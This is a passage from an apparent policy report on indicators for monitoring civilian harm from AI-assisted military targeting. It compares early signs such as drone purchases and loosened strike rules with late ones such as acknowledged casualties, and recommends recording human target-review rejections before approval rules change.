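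The exposure term should be a number of strikes, so forecast deaths are also in the wrong unit. To convert deaths to AI-supported strikes, an analyst would need the number of strikes per death and the share of strikes that use AI. That share is not public for any war. The forecasts already include any deaths that AI will help to cause, so adding a separate estimate of AI-related deaths would count some people twice. The forecasts are better suited to deciding where monitors should be ready to collect strike records.

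### Early and late signs

Some indicators change before an army uses AI in a new way, and others change only after people have been hurt. Combining both kinds in one index hides this difference.

| Sign | Example | Timing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases | Ukraine's first 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024 | Usually before use | The army may not switch on the autonomous functions |
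| Changes to rules | Looser US rules for strikes in Somalia, shortly before Maven arrived | Before or during a rise in strikes | The new rules can raise harm without any AI |
| Changes to staffing | The cut in US Central Command's civilian casualty team from ten people to one | Shortly before the war in Iran | Other staff may take over the work |
| Acknowledged casualties | The Pentagon's acceptance, in its report on 2025, of a Somali death from 2018 | Years afterwards | The cause may have nothing to do with AI |

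Early indicators produce more false alarms than late ones but leave time to act. Late indicators are firmer evidence of harm, but they often appear after the software, the commander and the rules have all changed.

General military spending figures come out every year, but they may be a poor early sign of military AI risk. A software licence costs little compared with ships and aircraft, so a large change in the use of AI may hardly affect the total. SIPRI (2026) reports that world military spending rose for the 11th year in a row in 2025, to $2.9 trillion. Spending fell by 7.5 per cent in the United States, largely because of reduced military aid, and by 4.9 per cent in Israel. Yet both countries continued to use their AI targeting systems, which are the best documented.

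Rule changes are more informative when they concern a specific human task. If a government stopped requiring a person to approve each target, the change would apply to every later attack, including those with weapons it already owned. Monitors could then ask how many targets reviewers had rejected under the old rule and record the number before attacks under the new rule begin, because it may be too late to find out afterward.
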